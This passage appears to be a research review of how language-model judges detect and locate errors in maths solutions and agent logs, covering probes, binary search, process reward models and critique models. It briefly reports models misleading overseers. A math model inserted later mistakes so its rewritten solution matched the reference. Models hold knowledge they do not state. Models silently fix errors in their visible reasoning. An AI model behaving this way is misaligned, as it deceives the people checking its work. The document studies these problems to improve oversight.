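Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models flawed solutions and asked them to find the first wrong step. The 1,002 solutions in the VtG dataset were for grade-school problems and had about six steps each. The 2,077 taken from PRM800K were for harder problems and had about 13.

In one problem, a space station has three identical sections, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens. The station has 72 rooms in all, and the student must find how many are kitchens. The student calls the number of kitchens per section *x*, correctly finds in five steps that *x* = 5, and then gives 5 as the total for the station instead of 15. The reference solution divides 72 by 3, subtracts the 19 bedrooms and bathrooms in each section, and multiplies by 3. It never uses *x*, so its steps don't match the student's.

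The researchers therefore also had each model rewrite the student's solution, using the reference but keeping the student's method. In the space-station example, the corrected version repeats the first five steps and changes the sixth. Average accuracy at naming the first wrong step was:

| What the model received | VtG, all six models | VtG, without Qwen Math | PRM800K, all six models | PRM800K, without Qwen Math |
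|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and flawed solution | 49% | 50% | 29% | 30% |
| The same, plus a reference solution | 55% | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| The same, plus a corrected version of the flawed solution | 56% | 64% | 40% | 44% |

These averages are calculated from the scores for individual models. Srivatsa and colleagues' own figures are 54% and 36% with the reference, and 57% and 40% with the corrected version. Guessing a step at random scores 18% on VtG and 10% on PRM800K.

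A worked solution helps, and it helps more when its steps match the student's, as the first explanation predicts. But not having one explains only part of the problem. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, most models' corrected versions were accurate more than 93% of the time. A judge with an accurate correction mostly has to find the first step where the two versions differ. Yet even excluding Qwen Math, the models failed to find it for about a third of the VtG solutions and more than half of the PRM800K solutions.

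The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, fell on VtG from 45% without help to 30% with the reference solution and 19% with its own corrected version of the student's solution. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the student's first error in place and made new mistakes later so that the final answer would match the reference. In one case it gave several contradictory values for *x*, although it could solve the problem correctly by itself.

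Across all the models, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could locate the error in someone else's solution. This would be expected if solving the problem gives the model an answer to compare with the solution's answer but doesn't show where the error is. However, every solution in the study was flawed, so the study can't show how often judges reach their verdicts by comparing answers. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may be better at comparing two solutions.

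### Location information inside the model

A judge's internal activity may contain information that its answer doesn't. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven small open models, using logs from Who&When, the benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. They ran each log through a model and recorded its internal activity at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the recorded values to score how likely each step is to be the decisive one. The probe's prediction for a new log is the step with the highest score.

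A probe doesn't change the model's answer, so the researchers also tried a method they call grafting. It uses attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. For each head, they measured which step received the most attention just before the model answered. They kept up to five "locator" heads for which this step most often matched the labelled step in the training logs. They also identified "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model outputs. On a new log, grafting selects a step by a vote over the locator heads' most-attended steps, then adds a signal to the writer heads that makes the model more likely to output that step's number.

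The table shows how often each method found the right step. The best prompt is the best of three, chosen separately for each model and type of log:

| | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, short logs | 14% | 48% | 30% |
| Qwen 7B, long logs | 7% | 29% | 11% |
| Average of seven models, short logs | 18% | 43% | 31% |
| Average of seven models, long logs | 8% | 24% | 21% |

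Zheng and colleagues call the difference between prompt and probe a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They don't compare the probe with the position rules in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. The best of those rules always picks the first step on short logs, scoring 16%, and the last step on long logs, scoring 12%. These rules can't explain the probe's 48% on short logs, although a rule that also used the log's length might do somewhat better than 16%. The evidence is weaker on long logs, where the probe apparently got 8 of only 28 test logs right and always picking the last step would get about 3.

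Qwen 7B's best prompt scored 14%, no better than always naming the first step, so the probe had a very low baseline to beat. GPT-5.6 Terra, a strong model, reached 52% with an ordinary prompt, which is about as accurate as the probe was on the small model.

The probe also had an advantage over the prompts because it learned from labelled logs. It could have learned which kinds of step the annotators tend to blame, rather than finding information that the model would otherwise have used. Xu and Gao also trained a probe, on Qwen3-8B, to find the errors in AFTraj. It located 78% of the planted errors but only 31% of the natural ones, although the two groups also differ in subject matter. GPT-4.1 located 55% of the natural errors with a prompt.

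Grafting has a similar limitation. The researchers used labels to choose the locator heads, and a strong enough signal would make the model repeat those heads' vote whatever it would otherwise have answered. The improvement shows that the heads' attention contains useful information about the error's location, but not that a weak connection between locator and writer heads caused the original mistakes.

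*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the information doesn't come only from labels. Its method, SOAP, learns what steps usually look like inside a model from failed logs with no labelled steps, and gives a high error score to steps that fit the pattern poorly, though the researchers used some labelled logs to choose its settings. With Qwen3.5-9B, these scores picked the right step in 39% of the short Who&When logs, compared with 17% when the same model read the whole log and answered. ErrorProbe, a more elaborate prompting method with one stage to analyse the log and another to verify the result, reached 40% with the same model. A better prompt may therefore get a model to report much of the information it seems to leave out.

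### An internal verdict without a location

A model's internal activity can also indicate whether there is an error without showing where it is. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied long mathematical solutions by two Qwen3 models. A probe on the models' internal activity predicted, with an AUC of 0.81, whether the final answer was right.

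To test location, the researchers looked for the step at which the model became unlikely to recover. They let the model continue from many points in each flawed solution and measured how often it reached the right answer. The target was the first step from which this rate stayed at or below 10%. They compared their probes with a baseline that ignores the solution's content and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through, usually well past the middle. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the target.

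For the smaller model, they trained a probe specifically to find this step and tested it on 2,289 solutions. It didn't outperform the rule in any of the ten training runs. Averaging the answers of five probes beat the rule, but only with one of the two training settings, so the model's activity contains at least some information about location. The labels were also noisy, because the researchers tried only 4 to 16 continuations at each point they checked, and the step where a solution becomes unrecoverable isn't necessarily the first wrong one. The result doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, but it shows that a model's internal activity can predict failure well and still be a poor guide to location.

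In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe applied after a model's first reasoning step predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.79. A classifier using only the text of that step reached 0.59. No error had yet appeared in the text, so the probe could not have been locating one. Its signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is for the model. A judge with a similar signal could correctly flag a solution as suspect without being able to identify the faulty step.

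The researchers also replaced the internal activity in wrong solutions with activity from correct ones. The output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero, so they describe the signal as useful for diagnosis but not as a cause of the error.

### Errors that spread

In one Who&When log, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. It spends the following steps trying to recover and goes off course again. The failed attempts are easier to notice than the click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this "downstream contamination", and SOAP tries to correct for it by passing evidence from later steps back to the ones they depend on:

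new score of a step = its own error score + γ × average error score of the later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that attend more to the step being scored, and γ sets the strength of the correction. In the log about the museum's closing time, the search agent reports the wrong time at step 2 and the checking agent confirms it at step 4. If step 2 has an error score of 0.5 and step 4 has 0.6, the judge would pick step 4. If the average is 0.55 for the steps that depend on step 2 and 0.3 for those that depend on step 4, then with γ = 0.6 the new scores are 0.83 and 0.78, and the judge picks step 2 instead.

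On the short logs, this correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. A simpler correction that penalizes later steps reached only 40.7%, so most of the gain came from tracing which steps depend on which. But the gain amounts to only about five more correct answers on 63 test logs. Accuracy rose by about one point on the long logs, and from 61.4% to 61.8% on CORRECT-Error, a collection of over 2,000 logs. SOAP also scores each step separately before the correction, whereas a prompted judge can read the whole log and might already account for the dependencies.

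Srivatsa and colleagues found that whether models place an error too early or too late depends on the type of error. When a student had misread the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred, perhaps because a solution to the wrong question can be consistent for many steps. They tended to place errors involving a missing or an extra variable slightly too early, and they showed no clear tendency in either direction for calculation mistakes. This suggests that spreading errors are not the main cause of wrong locations, since they would usually lead judges to name a step that is too late.

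Some researchers already account for this in their prompts. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model not to solve the problem again, which addresses answer comparison, and to look for "the originating step, not just the symptom", which addresses spreading errors.

### Surface features that suggest an error

Features of a whole text can predict an error without showing where it is. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven such features, none of which identifies a wrong step. They include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of sentences. The classifier predicted whether the answer was right with an AUC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, not far below the probe's 0.81.

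Such cues can be unreliable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tests a monitor that measures how much an agent's messages differ from those in successful runs. In the customer-service runs, its AUC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when a local open model did. The monitor's scores evidently depended on something about the conversations with GPT-4o that was only indirectly related to whether the agent completed the task.

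A judge may also use a cue to find the right location without understanding the error. Xu and Gao's word-based classifier, which found every planted error in the text-game runs, also found the error in 95% of 3,276 runs of a second agent. That agent's recorded reasoning nearly always continued to the end of the run, so the classifier must have relied on the wording of individual steps.

Xu and Gao also changed the cues and checked whether the answers changed, because a cue can exist without judges using it. In one test on the text-game runs, they added a generic sentence to every step after the error, so that the recorded reasoning no longer stopped at the error. Of 536 correct answers by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, only one moved to the last step, where the reasoning now ended. Rewording the faulty step while keeping its meaning also made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 and Claude.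 Removing the reasoning lowered all three judges' accuracy by more than 40 points, so they depended on its content.

These tests concern error locations. Researchers could test whether surface cues affect verdicts by adding needless checking and backtracking to sound solutions and measuring how many more of them a judge rejects.

### Weighing the explanations

Several of these explanations can apply to the same mistake. Suppose a student misreads a question, and the judge solves the problem correctly and notices only at the last line that the student's answer differs. The judge found the error by comparing answers, and the error had also spread through the solution.

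Answer comparison has the clearest experimental support, because giving models a worked solution improved localization on both datasets. Probing produced larger gains, but these are harder to interpret because the probes learned from labels and the prompted models were weak. Correcting for the spread of errors made a noticeable difference on only one of the three sets of logs. Surface features can be enough to reach a verdict without showing where the error is, but there is little evidence so far of how much prompted judges rely on them.

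A more direct test would measure verdicts and locations in the same experiment. In the theatre problem, one could leave the sign error in step 4 but change the last line to the correct answer, 40 child tickets. A judge that only compares answers would accept this solution, while one that follows the steps would still reject it, though it might also mark the last step as an error.

### Finding the sentence but misjudging it

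The opposite pattern also occurs. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* tested 15 open models on four sets of medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes come in pairs that differ in one sentence, which is correct in one note and wrong in the other. The models judged each note separately. They had to quote any wrong passage and then answer whether the note contained an error.

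In one pair, the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae* as the cause of an infection, and the altered note names *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. There are four possible results:

| Verdict on the altered note | Verdict on the correct note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No error | Both correct |
| Error | Error | Only the altered note judged correctly |
| No error | No error | Only the correct note judged correctly |
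| No error | Error | Both wrong |

The Both-Correct Rate is the share of pairs with the first result:

Both-Correct Rate = (pairs where the judge flags the altered note and accepts the correct one) ÷ (all pairs)

Suppose a model answers "error" for both notes in a pair, quoting the sentence about *Streptococcus* in the first and the sentence about *Haemophilus* in the second. It has detected and located the error in the altered note, but the pair doesn't count toward its Both-Correct Rate because it also flagged the unaltered note. A model that called every note erroneous would have a Both-Correct Rate of zero, even though its F1 for detection would be 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of altered and unaltered notes.

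Tossing a coin for each note gives a Both-Correct Rate of 25%. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, averaged 28%. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the altered notes but accepted only 7% of the correct ones, and its Both-Correct Rate was under 5%. Yet it had one of the three highest F1 scores on the largest English set.

A model that judges both notes correctly in fewer than 25% of pairs isn't necessarily worse than chance at telling them apart. Two nearly identical notes tend to get the same verdict, which makes it rarer for a model to judge both correctly or both wrongly (the first and last results in the table). A fairer comparison is between the rates of these two results, which would be equal if the model couldn't tell the notes apart. The difference between them equals the share of altered notes flagged minus the share of correct notes flagged. For Qwen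 3-32B the difference is about 21 points. It judged both notes correctly in 28% of pairs, so it judged both wrongly in roughly 7%. For Gemma 3-4B the difference is only about one point.

The researchers then examined the pairs where a model had said both notes contained an error. On the largest English set, the models had quoted the altered sentence from the note with the error in 70% of these pairs on average, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. The rate was 87% on the other English set, 70% on the Chinese set and 42% on the Japanese set. In 38% of the pairs on the largest English set, the models quoted the relevant sentence from both notes, including the one where it was correct.

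Part of this success may come from picking the kinds of sentence that usually contain errors. The altered sentence often states a diagnosis, a treatment or the organism responsible, and the prompt listed these as possible errors. A model that always quoted the main diagnosis might do much better than 13% without detecting an error. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have focused on prominent medical terms. Always picking the most prominent medical claim would be a better baseline than picking a random sentence.

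The pattern also fits the signal-detection model, in which a judge with too low a threshold flags nearly everything but can still pick out the most suspicious sentence. But telling the models to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases didn't solve the problem. At least 13 of the 15 still had a Both-Correct Rate below 25%, and seven models went from flagging too many notes to flagging too few on at least one dataset.

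GPT-5 mini had a Both-Correct Rate of 42% on the largest English set, compared with 24% for the best open model. By the same calculation as for Qwen, GPT-5 mini judged both notes wrongly in about 4% of pairs.

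## Getting a location out of a judge that can only detect

If a judge gives reliable verdicts but poor locations, people can still use it to locate an error by asking for verdicts on parts of the output. They can also train a model to locate errors using only labels that mark each whole output right or wrong.

### Binary search

A prefix is the beginning of a solution, up to and including some step. Suppose a prefix counts as flawed exactly when it includes the first wrong step. Each verdict then shows whether that step is inside the prefix or after it, and so can halve the range where the error might be. In the ten-step theatre solution, the judge first calls steps 1 to 5 flawed, so the first error is in one of those five. It then accepts steps 1 to 3 and rejects steps 1 to 4, which locates the error in step 4 after three verdicts.

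A flawed solution of *n* steps takes about log₂(*n*) verdicts, or four for 16 steps. If each verdict is correct 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all four are correct with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The judge can do better by voting three times on each prefix. The majority is correct with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

and 0.972⁴ is about 89%, at a cost of 12 verdicts. Longer solutions lower these figures slowly. With 128 steps, the search needs seven verdicts and succeeds 48% of the time without voting and 82% with it.

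Voting helps less when a judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose the judge is always wrong about 5% of prefixes and makes random mistakes on the rest, so that a single verdict is still correct 90% of the time. With three votes per prefix, the judge then locates the error in 79% of cases, and no number of votes can raise this above 0.95⁴, or 81%. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a general limit for repeated attempts at a problem. If the correlation between their results is ρ, any number of attempts is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or two when ρ is 0.5.

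### Where the search fails

A judge can also make the same mistake on one prefix after another. For example, the judge that solved the theatre problem itself is looking for a number of child tickets other than 40. It accepts every prefix up to step 7, because none of them gives such a number, and rejects every prefix from step 8 on. Binary search then returns step 8, the same wrong location the judge might have given if asked directly. The search finds the first place where the judge's evidence appears, which isn't necessarily where the error is.

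Omissions cause a similar problem. If an answer should list two events but lists only one, every prefix looks unfinished, so the judge can object only at the end. An error that only later text reveals, such as a definition that conflicts with a theorem three pages on, will seem to be at the theorem.

Some prefixes look flawed even though the full solution is sound. Squaring both sides of √*x* = *x* − 2 gives *x* = 1 or *x* = 4, and a careful solution later discards 1 because it doesn't satisfy the original equation. *OPV* (2025), which presents a verifier for long solutions, instructs judges to count such a step as correct if a later step properly revises it. But a judge that sees only the prefix may reject it, and if the real error comes later, the search will never reach that error.

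Judges may also be weak at judging fragments. The binary-search prompt for Who&When tests something slightly different, because the judge has to choose which half of the log contains the mistake. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B found the decisive step with this prompt in 3% of the short Who&When logs but 60% of the CORRECT-Error logs. GPT-4o found it in 22% and 10%, respectively. A model that nearly always chose the same half would end up at the same end of every log, which could explain such erratic scores.

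### Checking every step

The alternative is to ask the judge about each step separately and name the first one it rejects. To locate an error in step *k*, the judge must accept all the earlier steps and reject step *k*, so with 90% accuracy on each step it succeeds with probability 0.9^*k*. The table compares the two methods on 16 steps, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent and the error is equally likely to be in any step. The last two columns show how often checking every step rejects a sound solution.

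| Accuracy of each verdict | Located by binary search | Located by checking every step | Sound 16-step solutions rejected | Sound 100-step solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 46% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 56% | 99% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 15% | 63% |

False alarms accumulate because a solution passes only if every step does. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) states this rule as a product over the steps and also requires each step to be free of every listed type of error. A judge that made a separate decision about each of five types would have 80 chances of a false alarm in a 16-step solution.

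A judge can raise a false alarm over something trivial. In Zhou and colleagues' study of verifier strictness, Qwen3-8B rejected a correct step for using a decimal approximation of √8, even though it also judged the final result to be right.

The table assumes that verdicts on steps and prefixes are equally accurate. This may understate how well step checks work, since judging one inference is often easier than judging everything up to that point. At 95% accuracy, checking every step locates the error about as often as binary search does at 90%. Step checks can also find several errors in one output. Checking only the most suspicious steps, as Wang and colleagues' Lean-assisted system does, can limit the false alarms.

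In the benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, steps that depend on an earlier error also count as wrong. Under that rule, each extra check is also another chance to flag a flawed solution at the wrong place.

### Step numbers and quotations

The answer format can matter as much as the judging. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested whether eight open models could find the errors in their own wrong answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The models had written their reasoning one step at a time. They were then shown it either as numbered steps, and asked to name the first wrong one, or as continuous text, and asked to quote the exact words where the error began.

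Overall, 26.9% of the quotations were unusable, compared with 0.8% of the step numbers. The rate for quotations varied by model, from 5% for Llama-70B to 58% for Qwen-7B.

The researchers then checked whether the reasoning before the named place was free of errors, which they call a clean prefix. It was in 65.5% of answers with step numbers and 47.5% of answers with quotations. Almost all of that difference comes from unusable quotations, since the rates among usable answers work out at about 66% and 65%. This comparison slightly favours quotations, because the weaker models produced more of the unusable ones. On answers where both formats worked, models with at least 14 billion parameters named a place after the first error 25% of the time with step numbers and 30% with quotations. The smaller models showed no clear difference. Numbering the steps therefore helps a model mostly with reporting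 a location and only modestly with finding it.

Checking for a clean prefix is also a lenient test, because a model that always named step 1 would pass every time. The larger models' answers clustered around the reference location, but that reference came from three Claude models, which all agreed on 68% of the errors.

### Using the location to correct the answer

The researchers used the locations for self-correction. The model discarded the named step and everything after it, then continued from there, up to ten times. When the steps it kept were free of errors, it reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as when they still contained the original error. Some of this difference may arise because a model is more likely both to locate and to correct errors in easier problems.

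With an oracle that identified wrong answers, the procedure raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. This gain overstates the value of locating the error because half of the test sets are multiple-choice, and a model with ten attempts and an oracle to stop it at the right answer can succeed partly by elimination. The researchers compared the procedure with a majority vote over ten samples, but not with restarting from the beginning under the same oracle.

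Without the oracle, each model had to decide for itself whether its answer was wrong. The researchers tested a version that passes the model's comments on the error to the later stages, and compared it with Self-Refine, in which a model writes feedback and then starts again. The gains are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Wrong answers flagged on the first check | Gain from locating and continuing | Advantage over Self-Refine |
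|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 85% | 22.2 | 2.4 (−0.2 to 5.0) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79% | 15.9 | 1.1 (−2.0 to 4.3) |
| Llama-70B | 43% | 3.9 | 3.7 (1.5 to 6.1) |
| Qwen-32B | 46% | 3.7 | 3.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Qwen-7B | 35% | 0.0 | −1.3 (−4.3 to 1.7) |

The two models that gained most were the ones that detected most of their wrong answers. For them, locating the error was not clearly better than starting again with feedback. Detection was the main obstacle for the others. Llama-70B accepted more than half of its wrong answers on the first check, so it never tried to locate the errors in them.

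### Learning locations from final answers

A program can easily check a final answer but has nothing to check in a prefix. Math-Shepherd, an early system for training process reward models, solved this by having a model finish the solution several times from each prefix. Researchers call each completion a rollout. The score of a prefix is

*c* = rollouts that reach the right answer ÷ all rollouts

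In the theatre problem, rollouts from step 3 should often reach 40 child tickets. Rollouts from step 4 inherit the wrong sign and usually reach 100. The drop in the score between steps 3 and 4 shows where the error is, without any step labels.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which combines rollouts with binary search. If at least one rollout from the middle of a flawed solution succeeds, the system searches the second half for the error; otherwise it searches the first half. With 16 steps and eight rollouts per prefix, this takes 32 rollouts instead of the 128 needed to test every prefix. The team used OmegaPRM to collect over 1.5 million step labels. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) applied the same kind of search to about 553,000 wrong solutions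 to problems with images.

The search relies on rollouts to show whether a prefix is correct, so it can misplace the error when they are misleading. If the model repairs a wrong step and still reaches the right answer, the search places the error too late. If the model makes its own mistakes after a correct prefix, the prefix can look flawed and the search can place the error too early. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise to these mistakes.

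Using more rollouts makes the method less likely to reject a sound prefix but more likely to accept a flawed one. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of rollouts from a sound prefix and repairs the error in 5% of rollouts from a flawed one. With eight rollouts, the method wrongly rejects the sound prefix 17% of the time and wrongly accepts the flawed one 34% of the time. With 32 rollouts, those rates are almost zero and 81%.

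*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on three kinds of step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates errors, the model trained on rollout labels did worst despite having the most data, the one trained on an AI judge's labels did better, and the one trained on human labels did best with the least data. But when the models picked the best of several solutions, those trained on AI and human labels did about equally well, averaging 65.3% and 64.9%. So a reward model can be good at choosing between solutions without being equally good at locating their errors.

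Two other methods try to avoid the label noise or the extra computation. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) lets the reward model correct training labels that it confidently predicts are wrong, which raised its average F1 for judging steps by up to 27 points. *AutoPSV* (2024) needs no rollouts for its step labels. It trains a verifier on final answers, uses it to score each prefix, and places the error at the step where the verifier's confidence drops by a large enough amount.

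### How much final answers can reveal

Outcome supervision trains a model on labels for whole outputs, and process supervision trains it on labels for individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), process supervision produced better reward models at every amount of data tested. Theorists disagree about whether that advantage is unavoidable.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that outcome supervision needs only moderately more data under certain conditions. Their method resembles working out prices from receipts that show only totals. If the same items appear in many different combinations, the totals are enough to estimate what each item contributes. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the error in the estimated value of a way of solving problems is at most proportional to

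*H*^1.5 × √(*C* ÷ *N*)

where *H* is the number of steps and *N* the number of outputs. *C* measures coverage, and it is large if the data rarely contain the steps that matter. With *C* fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many outputs. However, the bound concerns the total reward that a way of solving problems earns on average. Different divisions of the reward among the steps can give the same totals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee correct error locations.

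Emadi reaches a more pessimistic result by asking how much an outcome reveals about one early step. Later steps blur the evidence, for example when a model repairs an error or makes a new one. To tell a good step from a bad one, the number of outcomes must be at least

(1 − ε)² ÷ (η^*d* × Δ²)

Here ε is the acceptable error rate, *d* is the number of steps between the step being assessed and the outcome, and Δ² measures how much a good and a bad step differ in their immediate effect. At most a share η of that difference survives each later step. If Δ² is 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to assess a step about 110 steps before the end when η is 0.9, but only 32 steps before the end when η is 0.7.

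The two results are compatible because *C* can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Emadi argues that it does in this setting. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem where a learner that must gather its own data needs exponentially more of it without step rewards. The exponent depends on the complexity of the reward rather than the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller increase, in which a solution of *n* steps requires about *n* ÷ ln *n* times as many examples, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

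Emadi's limit applies to someone who judges a step only by how often solutions containing it succeed. A language model can also read the step and may know enough mathematics to see that the sign is wrong, so we learn more from the limit about the value of outcome labels than about the best possible judge.

### Agent failures without step labels

Rollouts are often impractical for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot simply go back and try again after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

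SOAP, the method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, works from recorded logs instead. It turns each step into a list of numbers by averaging a model's internal activity over the step's words. It then finds the main directions in which these lists vary across a set of failed logs and selects a band of neighbouring ones. Ordinary steps tend to have large components along the selected directions, so a step with small components gets a high error score. SOAP then applies its correction for errors that spread to later steps.

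The method needs little data. With 12 unlabelled logs, it found the decisive step in 43% of the short Who&When logs, compared with 48% when it used about three times as many. But its accuracy on the short logs depends heavily on the choice of band, which the researchers made using step labels on a fifth of the logs. Before the correction, the selected band scored 39% on the short logs, while the strongest directions and a random set each scored 13%. On the long logs, the strongest directions did as well as the selected band.

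SOAP may not depend much on whole-output labels either. When the researchers replaced the failed logs with an unlabelled mix of successful and failed new runs by GPT-4o, accuracy on the short logs was almost unchanged, at 47%. SOAP therefore seems to work mainly by recognizing unusual steps, with a few labelled examples to show which kinds matter.

Oh and colleagues use a different source of information, the change that reinforcement learning makes to a model. Such training rewards successful behaviour and makes some actions more likely than before. They score an action by

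β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

where β is a constant from the training. If the trained model is optimal for its training objective, this equals the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the model's average action in the same situation. Jia and colleagues had shown that advantages can serve as step rewards. To locate an error, Oh and colleagues name the step with the lowest score. On the long Who&When logs, this did about as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for the task.

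The exact result requires the model from just before reinforcement learning, which developers rarely publish, so Oh and colleagues usually substitute an earlier version. They tested this substitution on Sokoban, a puzzle game, by using the scores to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. They picked a successful attempt every time when they used the model from just before reinforcement learning, but did only 4.1 points better than a random choice when they used the substitute.

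## Written critiques and whether they name the real flaw

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an output. In the theatre solution, a judge that marks a span or names a step only points to step 4. A judge that writes a critique would add that the 9*a* needs a minus sign, a specific claim the reader can check. Critiques can also cover flaws that have no position, such as an event missing from a list. But unlike a span, a critique can identify the right step and give a false reason, or describe a problem that doesn't exist.

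Researchers train critique models mainly to help people evaluate work they would struggle to check alone. For that purpose, a model has to be able to explain a flaw as well as detect it.

### Putting discrimination and critique on one scale

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how far models' ability to detect errors differs from their ability to locate them. The models' main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one example, a model describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom and misses that the king is Steve from the video game Minecraft. A helpful critique is that the answer should mention the video game.

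The team, at OpenAI, trained each model on several tasks at once, including three that they then compared:

- generating an answer
- discriminating, which means estimating how likely it is that an answer contains a flaw
- critiquing, which means describing one flaw in an answer

Since one model did all three, a difference between the scores can't come from using a stronger model for one of the tasks.

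Saunders and colleagues put the tasks on one scale using a method called best-of-N. The model writes N answers to the same question (usually two), one is selected, and the researchers measure how good it is. The generator's score (G) is the quality of an average answer. For the discriminator's score (D), the model selects the answer it estimates is less likely to be flawed. For the critique score (C), the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious valid critique is selected.

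One quality measure is how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one. Choosing at random scores 50%. Always choosing the better of two answers scores 75%, because half the time the ordinary answer is the same one, and a tie counts as half a win. Both answers respond to the same question, so a discriminator can't raise its score by recognizing which questions are hard.

The three differences between these scores are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. D and C were both higher than G except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Which of the two was higher depended on the task:

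| Task | What a valid critique has to name | Better selector |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing one aspect of a text | A flaw that a person accepts as real | Discriminator |
| 3-SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses) | A clause that the values don't satisfy | Discriminator |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiques |
| RACE (multiple-choice questions about a passage) | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Critiques |

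The paper's appendix adds a task of putting words in alphabetical order to those where critiques did better.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticize. But their discrimination also improved, and the gap between discrimination (D) and critique (C) on summaries stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. The discriminator's lead may have shrunk with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE.

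### Why human checking favours critiques

The comparison gives critiques an advantage, because a person or a program checks them against the truth and nobody checks the discriminator's estimate. Suppose a model gives two answers to an addition problem, one right and one wrong. It has to write a critique of each, since the set-up always makes it name a flaw. Its critique of the right answer must be false, so the checker rejects it. Let *v* be the probability that its critique of the wrong answer is valid. If that critique fails too, the choice is a coin toss, so

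chance of selecting the right answer = *v* + (1 − *v*) ÷ 2 = (1 + *v*) ÷ 2

A model that could only guess which answer was wrong would score 50% as a discriminator. If it could still name a wrong digit in 40% of wrong answers, its critiques would select the right answer 70% of the time. The model can offer low-confidence critiques, and the checker discards the bad ones.

Saunders and colleagues suspect that this explains why critiques did better on the simple tasks, though they didn't test it. On summaries, critiques had the same kind of help and still did worse than the discriminator, so the models' real shortfall in explaining flaws was probably larger than the measured gap. The score rose when people checked eight critiques per answer instead of one, but it still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's. In a related test, the model rated its own critiques and used the ratings to tell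 honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. The model's discriminator did better than this method, however many critiques the model wrote.

The paper concludes that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. But some of that knowledge may not concern a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, and could then be right about a summary without having a flaw to describe. The human judgments behind the summary scores are also imperfect. People found something to criticize in 54% of the models' summaries when working alone and in 78% when they saw a model's critiques.

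The misleading summaries are a better test of whether critiques name the real flaw, because their writers had recorded what was wrong. Other people found the intended flaw in 27% of cases without help and in 45% with a model's critiques. The writers judged about the same share of all critiques valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the people with help weren't simply accepting more bad suggestions.

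Newer models can also correct an error without mentioning it, so a person relying on their written reasoning may not learn of it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts mistakes into that reasoning and finds that the models sometimes still reach the right final answer without acknowledging the mistake. The researchers extracted a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, and could control error detection by adding it.

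### CriticGPT

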